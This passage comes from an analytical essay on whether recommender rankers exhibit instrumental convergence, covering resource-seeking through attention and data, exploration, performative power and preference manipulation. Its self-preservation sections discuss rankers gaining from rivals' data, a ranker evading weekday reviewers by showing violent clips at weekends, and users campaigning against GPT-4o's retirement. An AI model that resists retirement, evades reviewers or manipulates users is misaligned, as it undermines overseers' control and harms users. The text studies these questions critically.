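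A supervised predictor can also have a long horizon if its labels cover later behaviour. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest ranker trained to predict whether users would come back to items they had saved. The labels cover returns within a day or within seven days, so an item can get credit for a return up to a week later without any reinforcement learning. Kuaishou's tests of two more recent systems measured whether people came back to the app as well as how long they used it. *SWIM* (2026) uses data on whole sessions to choose among about 70 candidate slates, and *HGenPush* (2026) chooses items for push notifications.

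| System | What it learns from | Reported change in live tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, Kuaishou | Time to return, watch time and interactions | Daily users +0.2%, seven-day retention +0.063% |
| Wu and colleagues, YouTube | Future satisfaction with watched videos | Long-term satisfaction +0.21%, then +0.66% from a better model of clicks |
| *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Pinterest | Returns to saved items within one or seven days | Clicks on revisited items +0.95% to +1.42% |
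| *SWIM*, Kuaishou | Responses over a session | Time in app +0.351%, seven-day retention +0.048% |
| *HGenPush*, Kuaishou | Clicks and viewing after a notification | Daily users +0.181%, clicks +1.577% |

These gains are small in percentage terms, but Kuaishou has more than 400 million daily users, so an increase of 0.2 per cent would be about 800,000 more people a day. The gains show that some deployed systems take later effects into account, as the instrumental convergence argument requires. The systems may not be changing what people want, though, because a ranker can also bring users back by finding videos they already like.

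Retention remains difficult to train on. Cai and colleagues point out that it depends on events outside the app, differs between weekdays and weekends, and can only be measured hours or days after the slate is shown. *SaFRO* (2026), a system for short-video search, instead uses a substitute reward based on behaviour around each search. This reward falls to zero if the user has to rephrase the query. Such a system may be designed to improve retention while rewarding its ranker only for fairly immediate results.

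Services that might be expected to want their users to leave have also tried longer horizons. The job-matching platform Wantedly Visit ran a live experiment in November and December 2025 that compared recommendations designed to keep users active with recommendations designed to produce the most matches. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) counted users as lost if they had been active before the test but did not return during it, so someone who stopped visiting because they had found a job would count as a loss.

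## User attention and interaction data as resources

A ranker that brings users back gets more of their attention and more records of what they click on. Bostrom's list of instrumental goals includes acquiring resources, and for a system that only orders items, the obvious candidates are attention and data.

### What counts as a resource

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's formal model of the thesis, a resource is something that makes more actions available. The world is divided into separate regions, and the actions the agent can take in each depend on the resources it assigns there. Extra resources never leave the agent worse off, because it can leave them unused. They have positive value if its best plan includes an action it couldn't take without them.

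In the model, an agent is indifferent to a region if its score stays the same whatever happens there, so its only reason to act there is to gain resources for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent can take resources from the region without any lasting loss, and these resources allow a better result elsewhere than it could otherwise reach, every optimal plan takes some of them. The same holds for an agent that cares somewhat about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is greater than anything it could lose there.

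Rankers need a slightly broader definition of a resource, because neither attention nor data adds to the slates they can output. Attention allows a slate to have an effect, and data helps the ranker choose it. We can call X a resource for a system if more of X would raise the reward the system could reach under many different objectives, and if optimising such an objective sometimes means giving up immediate reward to get X. Without the second condition, anything useful that a ranker collected as a by-product would count as a resource it was seeking.

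### Attention as a goal or a means

If a ranker's reward is watch time, attention is its final goal, so we don't need the instrumental convergence thesis to explain why it seeks attention. If the reward is sales, subscription renewals or satisfaction scores, attention is a means to it, since people rarely buy or enjoy things they haven't looked at.

Attention can also be a ranker's goal while serving the company as a means to revenue. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022), a paper on the influence of digital platforms, describes a video service that predicts watch time as a proxy for revenue.

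Suppose a shop's ranker can open with a slate of bestsellers or a slate of unusual items. The bestsellers have a 0.05 chance of producing a sale, after which the shopper leaves. The unusual items have only a 0.02 chance, but the shopper stays for two more slates, each with a 0.03 chance, for a total of 0.08 expected sales. A ranker that maximises total sales therefore opens with the unusual items, giving up 0.03 expected sales on the first slate to keep the shopper's attention. A ranker that maximises browsing time would open with the same slate, so we can't infer the ranker's objective from this choice.

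We could test whether a ranker maximises sales or browsing time by making attention useless for sales and retraining it. If everything on the later slates were sold out, the unusual items would produce 0.02 expected sales and the bestsellers 0.05. A ranker that maximised sales would switch to the bestsellers, while one that maximised browsing time would not. A subscription service could run a similar test on users who have cancelled for good, whose extra viewing counts towards watch time but not towards renewals.

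Engineers can usually read the reward formula, so experiments like these are more useful when people have chosen a ranker based on results the formula leaves out.

### The value of trying an uncertain item

Even a system that can only choose items can benefit from giving up some immediate reward to gather data. Suppose item A has a click rate of 0.55, estimated from many past showings. Item B is new, and its click rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the chance of a click on its first showing is 0.5. If the ranker has only one showing left, A is the better choice.

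With two showings left, choosing A twice gives 1.10 expected clicks. If the ranker tries B first, it has a 0.5 chance of a click. A click raises the estimate of B's rate to 2/3, so the ranker should show B again. If the user doesn't click, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the ranker should switch to A. The expected total is

0.5 + ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 0.55 ≈ 1.108.

Trying B gives up 0.05 expected clicks on the first showing and gains about 0.058 on the second, so it is worthwhile only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.86. With three showings and no discounting, the advantage grows, to 1.725 expected clicks against 1.65 for always showing A. But if A's click rate were above 5/9 (about 0.556), trying B would not be worthwhile with only two showings.

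The same information would help under the opposite objective. Suppose the two rates are the chances that a user reports a post, and the ranker has to minimise reports. It should show B first anyway, because B's expected rate is lower, so it gives up nothing to learn about B. If it then shows B again regardless of the result, it can expect 1.0 reports. If it switches to A after a report, it can expect about 0.94. The information would be worthless under an objective that didn't depend on B's rate, such as always showing the newest item.

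The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model already knows what each action will do, so it doesn't need to gather data to find out. They suggest that a model of less perfect agents might reveal further instrumental goals, including acquiring computing power and some kinds of information.

### How deployed rankers explore

Exploration means choosing an action partly to learn from the result. One simple method replaces a small share of recommendations with random ones. Another, Thompson sampling, randomly draws a plausible click rate for each item and shows the item with the highest draw. Items with uncertain click rates sometimes get high draws, so the ranker tries them, but it does so less often as evidence builds up that users rarely click them.

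On large platforms, engineers often build exploration into the system. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a short-video service that reserves places for exploration and samples scores much as Thompson sampling does. *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports work to improve a Google recommender that fills some places with the items it rates most likely and chooses the rest at random according to their probabilities.

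Chen and colleagues treated as established that exploration reduces a model's uncertainty, and studied whether helping users discover new interests also improves their experience. In live tests on a platform with billions of users, they compared two changes to training. The first added a bonus for spreading the model's probabilities over more items. This bonus made recommendations more varied but did not significantly improve the main measure of users' enjoyment, and a stronger bonus made the results slightly worse.

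The other change quadrupled the reward when a user responded well to a topic they hadn't engaged with in the past week. Over six weeks, this raised enjoyment and the number of days users returned, although the model had become 13.7 per cent less accurate on past data. Users also engaged with more topics than the comparison group, and the gap widened over time. The experiment doesn't show whether the recommender was finding interests users already had or creating new ones.

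These results are good evidence that discovery can benefit a platform, but they don't show a ranker pursuing discovery as a means to another goal. The engineers wrote a reward for discovery into the objective, which made discovery part of the model's final goal.

Su and colleagues report that ordinary A/B tests often find exploration has no effect on engagement or reduces it. Such tests can miss much of the benefit because both groups usually share a catalogue. If users in one group try a new video and like it, the ranker can then recommend it to the other group, which took no part in the trial. Over three months of exploration, discoverable content grew by about 50 per cent. In a separate test, shrinking the catalogue reduced the number of satisfied daily users. Together, the results suggest that exploration has long-term value, although this conclusion combines two experiments.

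Choosing rankers by A/B tests may work against exploration. Engineers who always keep the version with the highest engagement may discard one whose exploration would have helped everyone.

### Exploration that a system learns

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested whether a system could learn to explore without any reward for doing so. They trained a small language model to choose repeatedly among three options with unknown success rates, which stayed fixed for an average of 30 rounds before changing. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, the model scored 0.70 and Thompson sampling scored 0.61.

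The model did better than random choice only when the task repeated and it had a memory of earlier results. When the success rates changed after every round, its score fell to 0.04, which was indistinguishable from random. It also did no better than random when the researchers cut its memory to 32 tokens. Feeds generally meet both conditions, since the same users and videos keep coming back and the platform logs what happened.

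The model still explored when Rentschler and Roberts gave later rounds no weight in training. They attribute this to behaviour that resembled Thompson sampling. The model's choices varied almost at random when it had little experience and became more consistent as evidence accumulated. A ranker that behaved this way would collect useful data even if its objective gave that data no value. In a harder task, finding a route across a grid, giving weight to later rounds raised the score from 0.41 to 0.67.

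This is limited evidence that a feed's ranker would learn to explore, because the researchers trained the model on records of entirely random choices, which already included plenty of exploration. A ranker that learns from its own slates may have few records of the items it usually avoids.

Learning to explore is also hardest when exploring means giving up reward. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, by Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), describes a circular problem in which a learner can't tell that information is valuable until it knows how to use it, and can't learn to use information it hasn't gathered. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) reports that leading methods that maximise total reward get stuck without exploring when exploration means giving up early reward. But the definition of a resource requires the system to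 give up immediate reward for data.

### What the company can do with attention and data

Attention is less versatile for a ranker than money is for its owner, who can save it, exchange it and spend it almost anywhere. A ranker can't save an hour of Alice's viewing for next week, exchange it for an hour of Bob's or use it outside the feed. The nearest thing to saving attention is a habit of returning, which retention-trained rankers are designed to encourage.

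Interaction data is more like an ordinary resource than attention is, because a platform can store and reuse it, and one user's clicks can improve predictions for another. But the platform's staff decide what to log, how long to keep it and when to retrain the ranker. The ranker affects only which responses enter the log, and it can't ask users questions as a conversational system can.

The company can sell advertising alongside the feed, spend the revenue on servers and use the data to train other models. In this respect it closely resembles the agent Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe, which can gather resources in one region and use them in another. The company therefore has a reason to value attention under almost any business plan, but that reason affects the ranker only through the objective its engineers write or the versions they keep.

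### Does more data give a lasting advantage?

Extra data is worth less to a platform that already has plenty. Suppose users click on one item with probability 0.55 and on another with probability 0.45, and a ranker chooses whichever did better in an equal number of trials. It chooses the better item about 67 per cent of the time after 10 trials of each, about 92 per cent after 100, and practically 100 per cent after 10,000. Each wrong choice loses 0.1 expected clicks, so going from 10 trials to 100 gains about 0.025 clicks per showing, while going from 100 to 10,000 gains only about 0.008.

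A smaller rival could therefore catch up quickly on popular items, but a large platform would keep its advantage for longer on obscure items and unusual tastes, where even it has few observations.

Data also loses value as conditions change. In Rentschler and Roberts's three-option task, the model scored 0.33 when success rates stayed the same for 3 rounds on average, 0.51 when they did so for 10 and 0.70 for 30. More memory didn't always help, since increasing it from 256 to 1,024 tokens brought no improvement. On a video service, new clips constantly arrive without any history, so an advantage built on old records fades unless the platform keeps collecting new data.

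Some large platforms leave much of their data unused. LinkedIn discards about nine tenths of the impressions that drew no click, and YouTube's learned ranking function trains on only a few days of user histories. This suggests that the extra records would add little, although the engineers may be saving computing power. These practices don't show whether a large platform can stay ahead of a smaller one. Testing that would require comparing the same ranker with different amounts of data over a long period.

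### Performative power

Besides learning more about people, a platform can improve its predictions by making its audience more predictable, as in the simulated feed that Krueger and colleagues built. Hardt and colleagues suggest that a video platform could reward creators for making consistent videos, so that their popularity became easier to forecast. They define performative power to measure how far a platform can steer people in this way:

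P = sup over f of (1/|U|) · Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here U is the set of participants and f is an action the platform could take, such as using a different ranking model. For each participant u, z(u) is their current behaviour and z_f(u) is what it would be after f. The function dist measures the difference between the two, and E averages over chance. The platform's performative power is the largest average change that any available action could produce, or the limit such changes approach (the supremum, written sup).

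Suppose three people watch 30, 60 and 90 minutes of political video a week, and the most disruptive alternative ranking would change these to 40, 60 and 70. The changes are 10, 0 and 20 minutes, so performative power is the average, 10 minutes. It counts increases and decreases alike and doesn't depend on what the platform is trying to achieve, whereas Turner and colleagues' POWER measures how well an agent could achieve a range of goals. The participants whose changes are measured can also be creators, and *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later account of the idea, suggests studying how ranking changes affect their wellbeing.

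Hardt and colleagues use the measure, P, to set an upper limit on how much a platform could gain by steering people. They compare a model trained on past data with the model that would perform best once people have responded to it. After deployment, the first model's average loss exceeds the second's by at most 4LP, where L limits how quickly the loss can change as people's behaviour changes. If L is 1 and P is 0.01, steering can reduce the average loss by at most 0.04. A large P allows a larger gain but doesn't guarantee one, because people may change in ways that don't help the platform.

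Competition can reduce performative power. Hardt and colleagues analyse a simple market in which people alter their behaviour to get a favourable decision from a platform. The platform's power is limited by how much more it offers than the best alternative, and is greatest when the platform can tailor decisions to each person. When two platforms offer perfect substitutes, the power of each can fall to zero. Real feeds are rarely such close substitutes, since people who switch would have to leave behind their contacts and the history that shapes their recommendations.

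Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how much web search engines can redirect clicks. More than 80 participants installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results during everyday use, and it recorded about 57,000 queries over five months. On Google, moving the top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42 per cent on average, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. When the page also included advertisements or shopping boxes, rearrangement reduced clicks by 66 per cent.

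The experiment is strong evidence that reordering alone can redirect attention, at least among these participants. It measured which result people clicked, but not whether the order made them search more often or changed what they wanted later.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues designed the study around a European antitrust case in which Google had used this kind of influence. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favouring Google's own shopping comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its search results and displayed its own in prominent boxes, so the attention it gained in search brought visitors to another part of its business.

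## Whether a ranker can act to preserve itself

Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't win games while it is off. A ranker would show something similar if it tended to choose slates that kept it running. This requires two things:

- A route: some slates must make the ranker's continued operation more likely than others do.
- Credit: training, or the process by which people choose between versions, must favour slates for having that effect.

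"Continued operation" here means that a trained model, or an updated copy of it, keeps choosing slates. The definition includes updated copies because LinkedIn updates its models every day, so any exact set of weights is soon replaced.

### When a user leaves

A user who leaves for good produces no more clicks, so their departure resembles a shutdown for a ranker with a long horizon. In the four-state example, departure was the only state from which the ranker could not reach any other. The ranker can influence departures because the slates it shows affect whether people return, and systems like Kuaishou's reward the policy for bringing people back sooner.

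For a ranker, losing a user is more like losing one game of chess than like being switched off, because the ranker keeps running. When one person leaves a service with 400 million daily users, it can serve everyone else as well as before.

A ranker that protected itself would also behave differently from one that only retained users. Suppose a user stays only for conspiracy videos, and the service's managers will replace the ranker if newspapers notice how many it shows. A self-protecting ranker would drop the videos and lose the user, while a ranker rewarded for each returning user would keep showing them. A ranker can also survive while losing users. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated feed, population-based training kept copying the most accurate learners while the audience narrowed to a single type of user. Retention is therefore better understood as keeping a resource, the user's attention,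 than as self-preservation.

### When engineers switch the model off

The order in which a ranker shows posts can weakly and indirectly affect whether engineers keep it. A feed that spreads a dangerous rumour may cause a scandal that leads the company to replace the ranker. Engineers also use their own product, so a feed that showed them posts praising its recommendations might make them slightly less likely to replace it.

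It is much harder to credit particular slates with keeping a ranker in service, because click logs don't record whether engineers later kept the model. Adding that information would help very little, since a platform that replaced its ranker twenty times a year would get only twenty labels, each applying to billions of slates at once. A model also learns nothing after engineers switch it off, so only a later model trained on the histories of several predecessors could learn which slates tend to come before a shutdown.

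Reinforcement learning does not by itself change this. It credits a slate with later reward, but that reward comes from the user, whose history continues when engineers change the ranker. If a slate leads someone to start following a serial and engineers replace the ranker a week later, the person's visits over the following month can still count towards that slate's value. The chess robot wins nothing while it is off, whereas the training objective of a ranker that learns from logs can include clicks collected by its replacement. Engineers could instead end every history on the day of the change. Reward would then stop on the same date for all slates, and the log would contain no evidence that some slates could have postponed the change.

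Krakovna and Kramar's result about avoiding shutdown concerns an agent that can choose whether to shut down. No slate gives a ranker that choice.

### When a rival wins the test

Engineers often retire a ranker because a new one has beaten it in an A/B test. This case meets both requirements, since a ranker's slates determine its score and the score determines which version stays. After many tests, the surviving rankers will be those whose slates score well, although none of them needs to represent the test, its rivals or its own survival. They usually survive by doing what the engineers wanted.

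A ranker can also affect the test by changing what its rival learns. Both versions often retrain on a common log during the test, so each learns from slates the other chose. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. In their model, a user's engagement depends on the algorithm's basic quality, the size of the catalogue and what the algorithm has learned from similar users.

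Suppose an old ranker explores widely and a new one hardly explores. Without fresh data, users click with probability 0.40 under the old ranker and 0.42 under the new one. Data from a full audience adds 0.10 to either ranker's click probability if the old ranker collected it, but only 0.04 if the new one did. Data from half the audience adds half as much.

| Arrangement | Old ranker | New ranker |
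|---|---|---|
| Each serves all users, at different times | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Each serves half the users, with shared data | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Each serves half the users, with separate data | 0.45 | 0.44 |

With shared data, both rankers gain 0.05 from the old ranker's exploration and 0.02 from the new one's data. The new ranker's click rate is 0.02 higher in the test, but switching everyone to it would lower the click rate by 0.04. The error of 0.06 equals the difference between the gains from each ranker's data when that ranker serves everyone, 0.10 − 0.04. Brennan and colleagues derive this result for a test that assigns half the users to each version at random. Keeping the data separate halves the error in this example, but each ranker then has less data to learn from, which can also bias the comparison.

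They simulated 100 users and a catalogue that grew to 1,000 items to see how large the bias could become. They compared pairs of algorithms, which included random choice and two standard methods based on similar users or items. In the worst cases, ordinary tests overstated how often people would accept an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. The bias often shrank as the algorithm served a larger share of users, which suggests that the algorithm had been benefiting from its competitor's exploration.

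Brennan and colleagues also examined a live test in which a large recommender promoted recently published content in some countries but not others. In the other countries, engagement with recent content was higher where users' interests overlapped more with those in the treated countries. This is consistent with data leaking from one group to the other, but the analysis compared periods before and during the test, and they don't consider it fully rigorous.

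Symbiosis bias is a second way a ranker's slates could help it survive, since a ranker whose slates gave its rival less useful training data would be harder to beat. Training on clicks does not reward this effect, but a long series of A/B tests might, because such tests can discourage exploration. Brennan and colleagues studied only single comparisons, so it is unknown whether this happens over many rounds.

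### When a successor learns from the log

Bostrom's list of instrumental goals includes keeping one's final goals unchanged. A ranker chooses the slates that produce much of its successor's training data, though it can't set its successor's objective.

An old error can persist in this way. Suppose a ranker has shown clip A 1,000 times and received 500 clicks, and has shown clip B ten times and received three. B's true click rate is 0.6, but the estimate from the log is 0.3. A successor that always shows the clip with the higher estimate will show A, collect no more data on B and pass the same error to the next model. A small amount of exploration corrects the error. If the successor shows B in 1 per cent of 10,000 daily impressions, it can expect about 60 clicks from those 100 showings a day, which raises the estimate to 63/110, or about 0.57, after one day.

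*Recommender Systems* (2023), an introduction to the field, warns that a recommender which learns from responses to its own output can get stuck in its assumptions, and recommends controlled exploration. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that including responses to past recommendations in the test data also distorts the evaluation of new models. A new model that would have recommended something unfamiliar may get no credit for it. Screening new models on old logs can therefore favour those that resemble the old ranker, which is the nearest thing here to a ranker preserving its own behaviour.

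Simulations show that such loops can strengthen a tendency as well as maintain it. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) simulated users choosing items from their recommendations, and repeatedly added those items to their profiles. Popular items became more dominant, profiles grew more alike, and the effects were generally stronger for users in the minority group. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes similar results for popularity in other simulations.

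*Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (2021) better indicates what causes the persistence. It simulated a system that recommends academic papers and retrained it several times on users' responses to its own recommendations. The share of recommended papers from outside the user's field kept falling with an ordinary model, but stayed stable when the researchers corrected for how likely users were to have seen each paper. A successor therefore need not inherit its predecessor's bias if its engineers correct for it.

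These studies are evidence that a ranker's behaviour can persist in its successors, but not that its goals can. They mostly retrain one kind of model, so they can't show how much of an old ranker's behaviour would survive a complete redesign. The log doesn't transmit the ranker's objective. If engineers replace a ranker that maximises clicks with one that maximises sales, the successor may inherit gaps in what the log covers, but it will use the log to increase sales. To preserve its goals, the old ranker would have to choose slates for their effect on its successor's training, and ordinary training on clicks doesn't reward that.

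### Users who campaign to keep a system

A system might also survive because its users defend it. The best-known example is GPT-4o, a conversational language model, not a ranker. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT for most users when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it within days after users protested under the hashtag #keep4o.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts during the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model, often as a companion, and about 13 per cent described depending on it for work. Many people also objected to losing the choice. The sample covers only people who posted publicly, so it is weak evidence of how most users felt.

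OpenAI's account confirms that the model's outputs could affect whether it stayed in operation. When announcing GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its conversational style and warmth. By January 2026 only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o each day, and OpenAI withdrew it on 13 February, about six months after restoring it.

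This time the campaign failed. Users planned street protests at OpenAI's headquarters (PiunikaWeb, 2026), and National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* described letters to investors and a petition with more than 20,000 signatures. In October a supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights so people could run it themselves, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). OpenAI still offers some versions to developers, but TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists 14 January 2027 as their end date.

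There is little sign that training rewarded GPT-4o for users' protests against its withdrawal. The protests came long after OpenAI had released the model, so they can't explain why its original training favoured a warm style. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. That could happen without any strategy on the model's part, because people like warm and agreeable answers, and a model that readily agrees with its users will also help them write a petition if they ask.

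OpenAI says feedback from the protests shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to new controls for warmth. Some of what users valued in GPT-4o may have outlasted the model, because people chose to reproduce it.

As with GPT-4o, people fought to keep GPT-5.6 when OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it would retire the model. Some users compared the retirement to losing a friend, according to ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発 「GPT-4o」に続き、旧モデルの存続求める声*. OpenAI replied that it generally retires models two generations old to free computing power. People may simply object to losing a system they are used to, which makes the GPT-4o protests weaker evidence that GPT-4o had unusual power over its users.

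A ranker is less likely to inspire this kind of loyalty, because few people know which version orders their feed. People do protest about platforms, though, and Lai mentions #RIPTwitter and #SaveTikTok among earlier campaigns. Suppose a government plans to close a video service, and clips opposing the closure are popular. A ranker that maximises clicks will show them widely and may help to keep itself running. But it would show the same clips even if the government ignored them, because they attract clicks, so its survival would be a side effect of the reward for clicks.

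### Fitness and self-preservation

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that "self-preservation" is only a metaphor for fitness under selection. Systems that people like or that score well stay in use, as do popular typefaces and kitchen knives. Calling this self-preservation suggests an aim that the system doesn't have.

Defenders of the term don't always claim that the system has an aim. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) defines an AI system's fitness as how far it propagates, and argues that systems which avoid deactivation will tend to propagate further. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay on chatbot personas that spread with their users' help, notes that biological parasites usually don't intend to exploit their hosts. A comparison with biology has to predict something, and *Persona Parasitology* applies this standard to the parasite idea. For a ranker,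 the useful prediction is that selection will favour whatever helps a version pass the selection process, including behaviour its engineers never wanted.

Suppose reviewers check a video feed for violent clips on weekdays and remove any ranker that shows too many. Of twenty versions, one happens to show most of its violent clips at weekends. It passes the checks, gets more clicks than the versions that avoid violence altogether, and stays in use. It shows users the same slates, and does them the same harm, as a ranker that was deliberately hiding violence from the reviewers. The sceptic is right that this ranker has no aim of surviving, but it still evades the engineers' checks.

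The lack of an aim does matter if the reviewers start checking on Sundays. As in the example of polarising posts, a planner could adapt at once, while the selected version would behave as before and fail the next check.

Selection also can't favour a strategy until a version that uses it appears. If a strategy needs ten independent features, each with an even chance of being present, only one version in 1,024 will have all ten, and a set of twenty versions has about a 2 per cent chance of including such a version. Repeated rounds of selection can build up the strategy gradually if each feature improves the score by itself, but if the features help only in combination, twenty versions will rarely include it.

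## What changing users' preferences counts as, and how designs try to prevent it

Suppose Nora, a new user of a news feed, mostly reads local news. Six months later she prefers political news. Her chance of clicking on a local post has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, and her chance of clicking on a political post has risen from 0.3 to 0.6. This is a preference shift, a change in what a user wants or chooses, whatever its cause.

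The click log shows that Nora changed but not why. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out that when a recommender keeps retraining on its users' behaviour, it is hard to tell whether it has learned about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

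### Five descriptions of one change

| Description | What happened to Nora | A fact that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | She found out that political decisions affect things she already cared about, such as the local hospital. | Whether her interest survives a check of what she read |
| Persuasion | Someone tried to interest her in politics, and she knew this and accepted their reasons. | Who made the attempt, and whether she noticed it |
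| Habit formation | She got used to reading whatever was at the top. | Whether her interest fades after some weeks of a differently ordered feed |
| Manipulation | The feed changed her covertly, in a way that served its objective and left her worse off. | The feed's training, her awareness of its influence, and how she would have fared otherwise |
| Control over part of the system's environment | The feed steered her interests to a particular state and kept them there. | Whether its slates push her back towards politics after a flood revives her interest in the town |

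Several of these descriptions can be true at once. The author of a post may have persuaded Nora with good arguments, while the ranker that put it at the top was only predicting a click. True information can also be used to manipulate. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who keeps a traveller off a plane by describing real recent crashes.

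The word "preference" can also mean several things. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Nora's clicks may show only that her short-term wants have changed. She may still think of herself as involved in her town, and regret that she no longer reads about it.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers AI systems that learn from people's moral judgements, which can change from one session to the next. It argues that these systems should follow legitimate changes and may ignore illegitimate ones, but that telling the two apart requires knowing what caused the change. The same applies to Nora, whose click rates would look identical under all five descriptions.

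### The four marks of manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues study manipulation that a system's designers did not intend. They found that definitions of manipulation draw on the ideas of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Each is harder to apply to a ranker than to a person.

A system has an incentive to change a user if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Nora used to click on local posts with probability 0.5 and now clicks on political posts with probability 0.6, so a ranker that gets credit for later clicks may have an incentive to change her. But an incentive is not enough for manipulation, because the ranker may never learn to act on it. An incentive isn't strictly necessary either, since a system with random settings could behave manipulatively by chance.

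Carroll and colleagues define intent in a way that doesn't require a mind. Under their definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) recommends this definition for the European Union's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques, because it separates systematic manipulation from accidents. It would be evidence of intent if the ranker kept showing Nora political posts while she rarely clicked on them, and did this only with users whose interests could change. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender behaved this way. Researchers still disagree about how to measure intent and how much of it manipulation requires. But if manipulation required no intent, a ranker that harmed Nora while trying out random posts would count as manipulating her.

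Covertness is how unaware a person is of the ways a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues use it to separate manipulation from persuasion, where the person knows about the influence and accepts it, and from coercion, where the person knows but doesn't accept it. Few users understand how a feed works, so almost any feed is covert to some extent. Asking Nora whether the feed made her more political could lead her to say yes. Instead of asking, Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring how well people understand a system, although even its designers may not know everything it does.

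Ashton and Franklin reject the requirement that manipulation be covert, arguing that people can be manipulated even when they know how the manipulation works. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation.

On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, a system harms a person if the person would have been better off without its action. Some influence that resembles manipulation is beneficial. For example, registering people as organ donors unless they opt out greatly increases registrations, because few people bother to change the default. Some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation to avoid having to judge harm, but this would include software that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more.

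If the ranker learned only from immediate clicks and Nora's interests changed by accident, the change was covert and perhaps harmful, but there was no incentive or intent behind it, so "side effect" describes it better than "manipulation".

### When influence resembles power

Changing a user is like gaining power if it lets the ranker earn more reward under many different objectives. Nora's shift doesn't do this. Suppose one ranker maximises clicks on local posts and another maximises clicks on political posts. Before the shift, their best click rates are 0.5 and 0.3. Afterwards, if neither ranker can easily change her interests again, they are 0.2 and 0.6. The average is 0.4 in both cases because the political ranker gains as much as the local one loses.

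Suppose instead that Nora had come to trust the feed and click on whatever it put first, with a probability of 0.7 for local posts and 0.6 for political ones. Both rankers would benefit, and so would a ranker with almost any other objective based on clicks. A habit of returning every day would have similar general value. But either change is only a side effect if training gives the ranker no credit for it.

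Definitions of an incentive differ on whether side effects count. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would under a policy that does nothing. This includes cases where the best slates of recommendations change a user's preferences only as a by-product. An instrumental control incentive exists only if the change in the user's preferences affects the reward.

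As in the break-even example, a long horizon can make changing a user worthwhile. Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove that a long enough horizon always makes it worthwhile when each action has only one possible result, the person can change only once and permanently, and the best average reward is higher after the change than without it.

### Compared with what?

Almost any feed changes the people who use it, so we can only judge whether Nora's shift was harmful by comparing it with a baseline. The simplest baseline is her initial preferences. By this measure, the feed raised her interest in politics by 0.3. The platform already has the data, but under this baseline every change is suspect, including those caused by what she learned from accurate news.

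Comparing the actual feed with a neutral one allows for changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose an election was approaching, and after six months of a neutral feed Nora would have clicked on local posts with probability 0.45 and political posts with probability 0.40. The actual feed then accounts for only 0.2 of her increased interest in politics.

It is unclear what makes a feed neutral. Carroll, Chan and colleagues list random recommendations, posts in reverse order of publication, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all as candidates. Random recommendations still influence users, because a mostly political catalogue produces a mostly political feed. People may also become more polarised without the feed, so staying close to that baseline doesn't guarantee a good result.

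Reflective endorsement means that Nora approves of her new interest when she thinks about it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are what we spontaneously want, from second-order desires, which are what we want to want. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires because they rely on behaviour, which is weak evidence of those desires. A click on a political argument looks the same in the log whether Nora is proud of her interest or ashamed of it. Brown also thinks that recommendations can help people understand themselves by leading them to question who they are, so he doesn't regard every change in preferences as a loss.

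The answer may depend on when someone asks. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine a user who asks an AI assistant to keep her to a healthy diet. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about health produces more satisfaction than encouraging good habits, and she ends up eating badly and approving of its help, which would have horrified her earlier self. If only Nora's later approval counted, a change to her preferences could likewise be justified even if the feed had caused her to approve of it.

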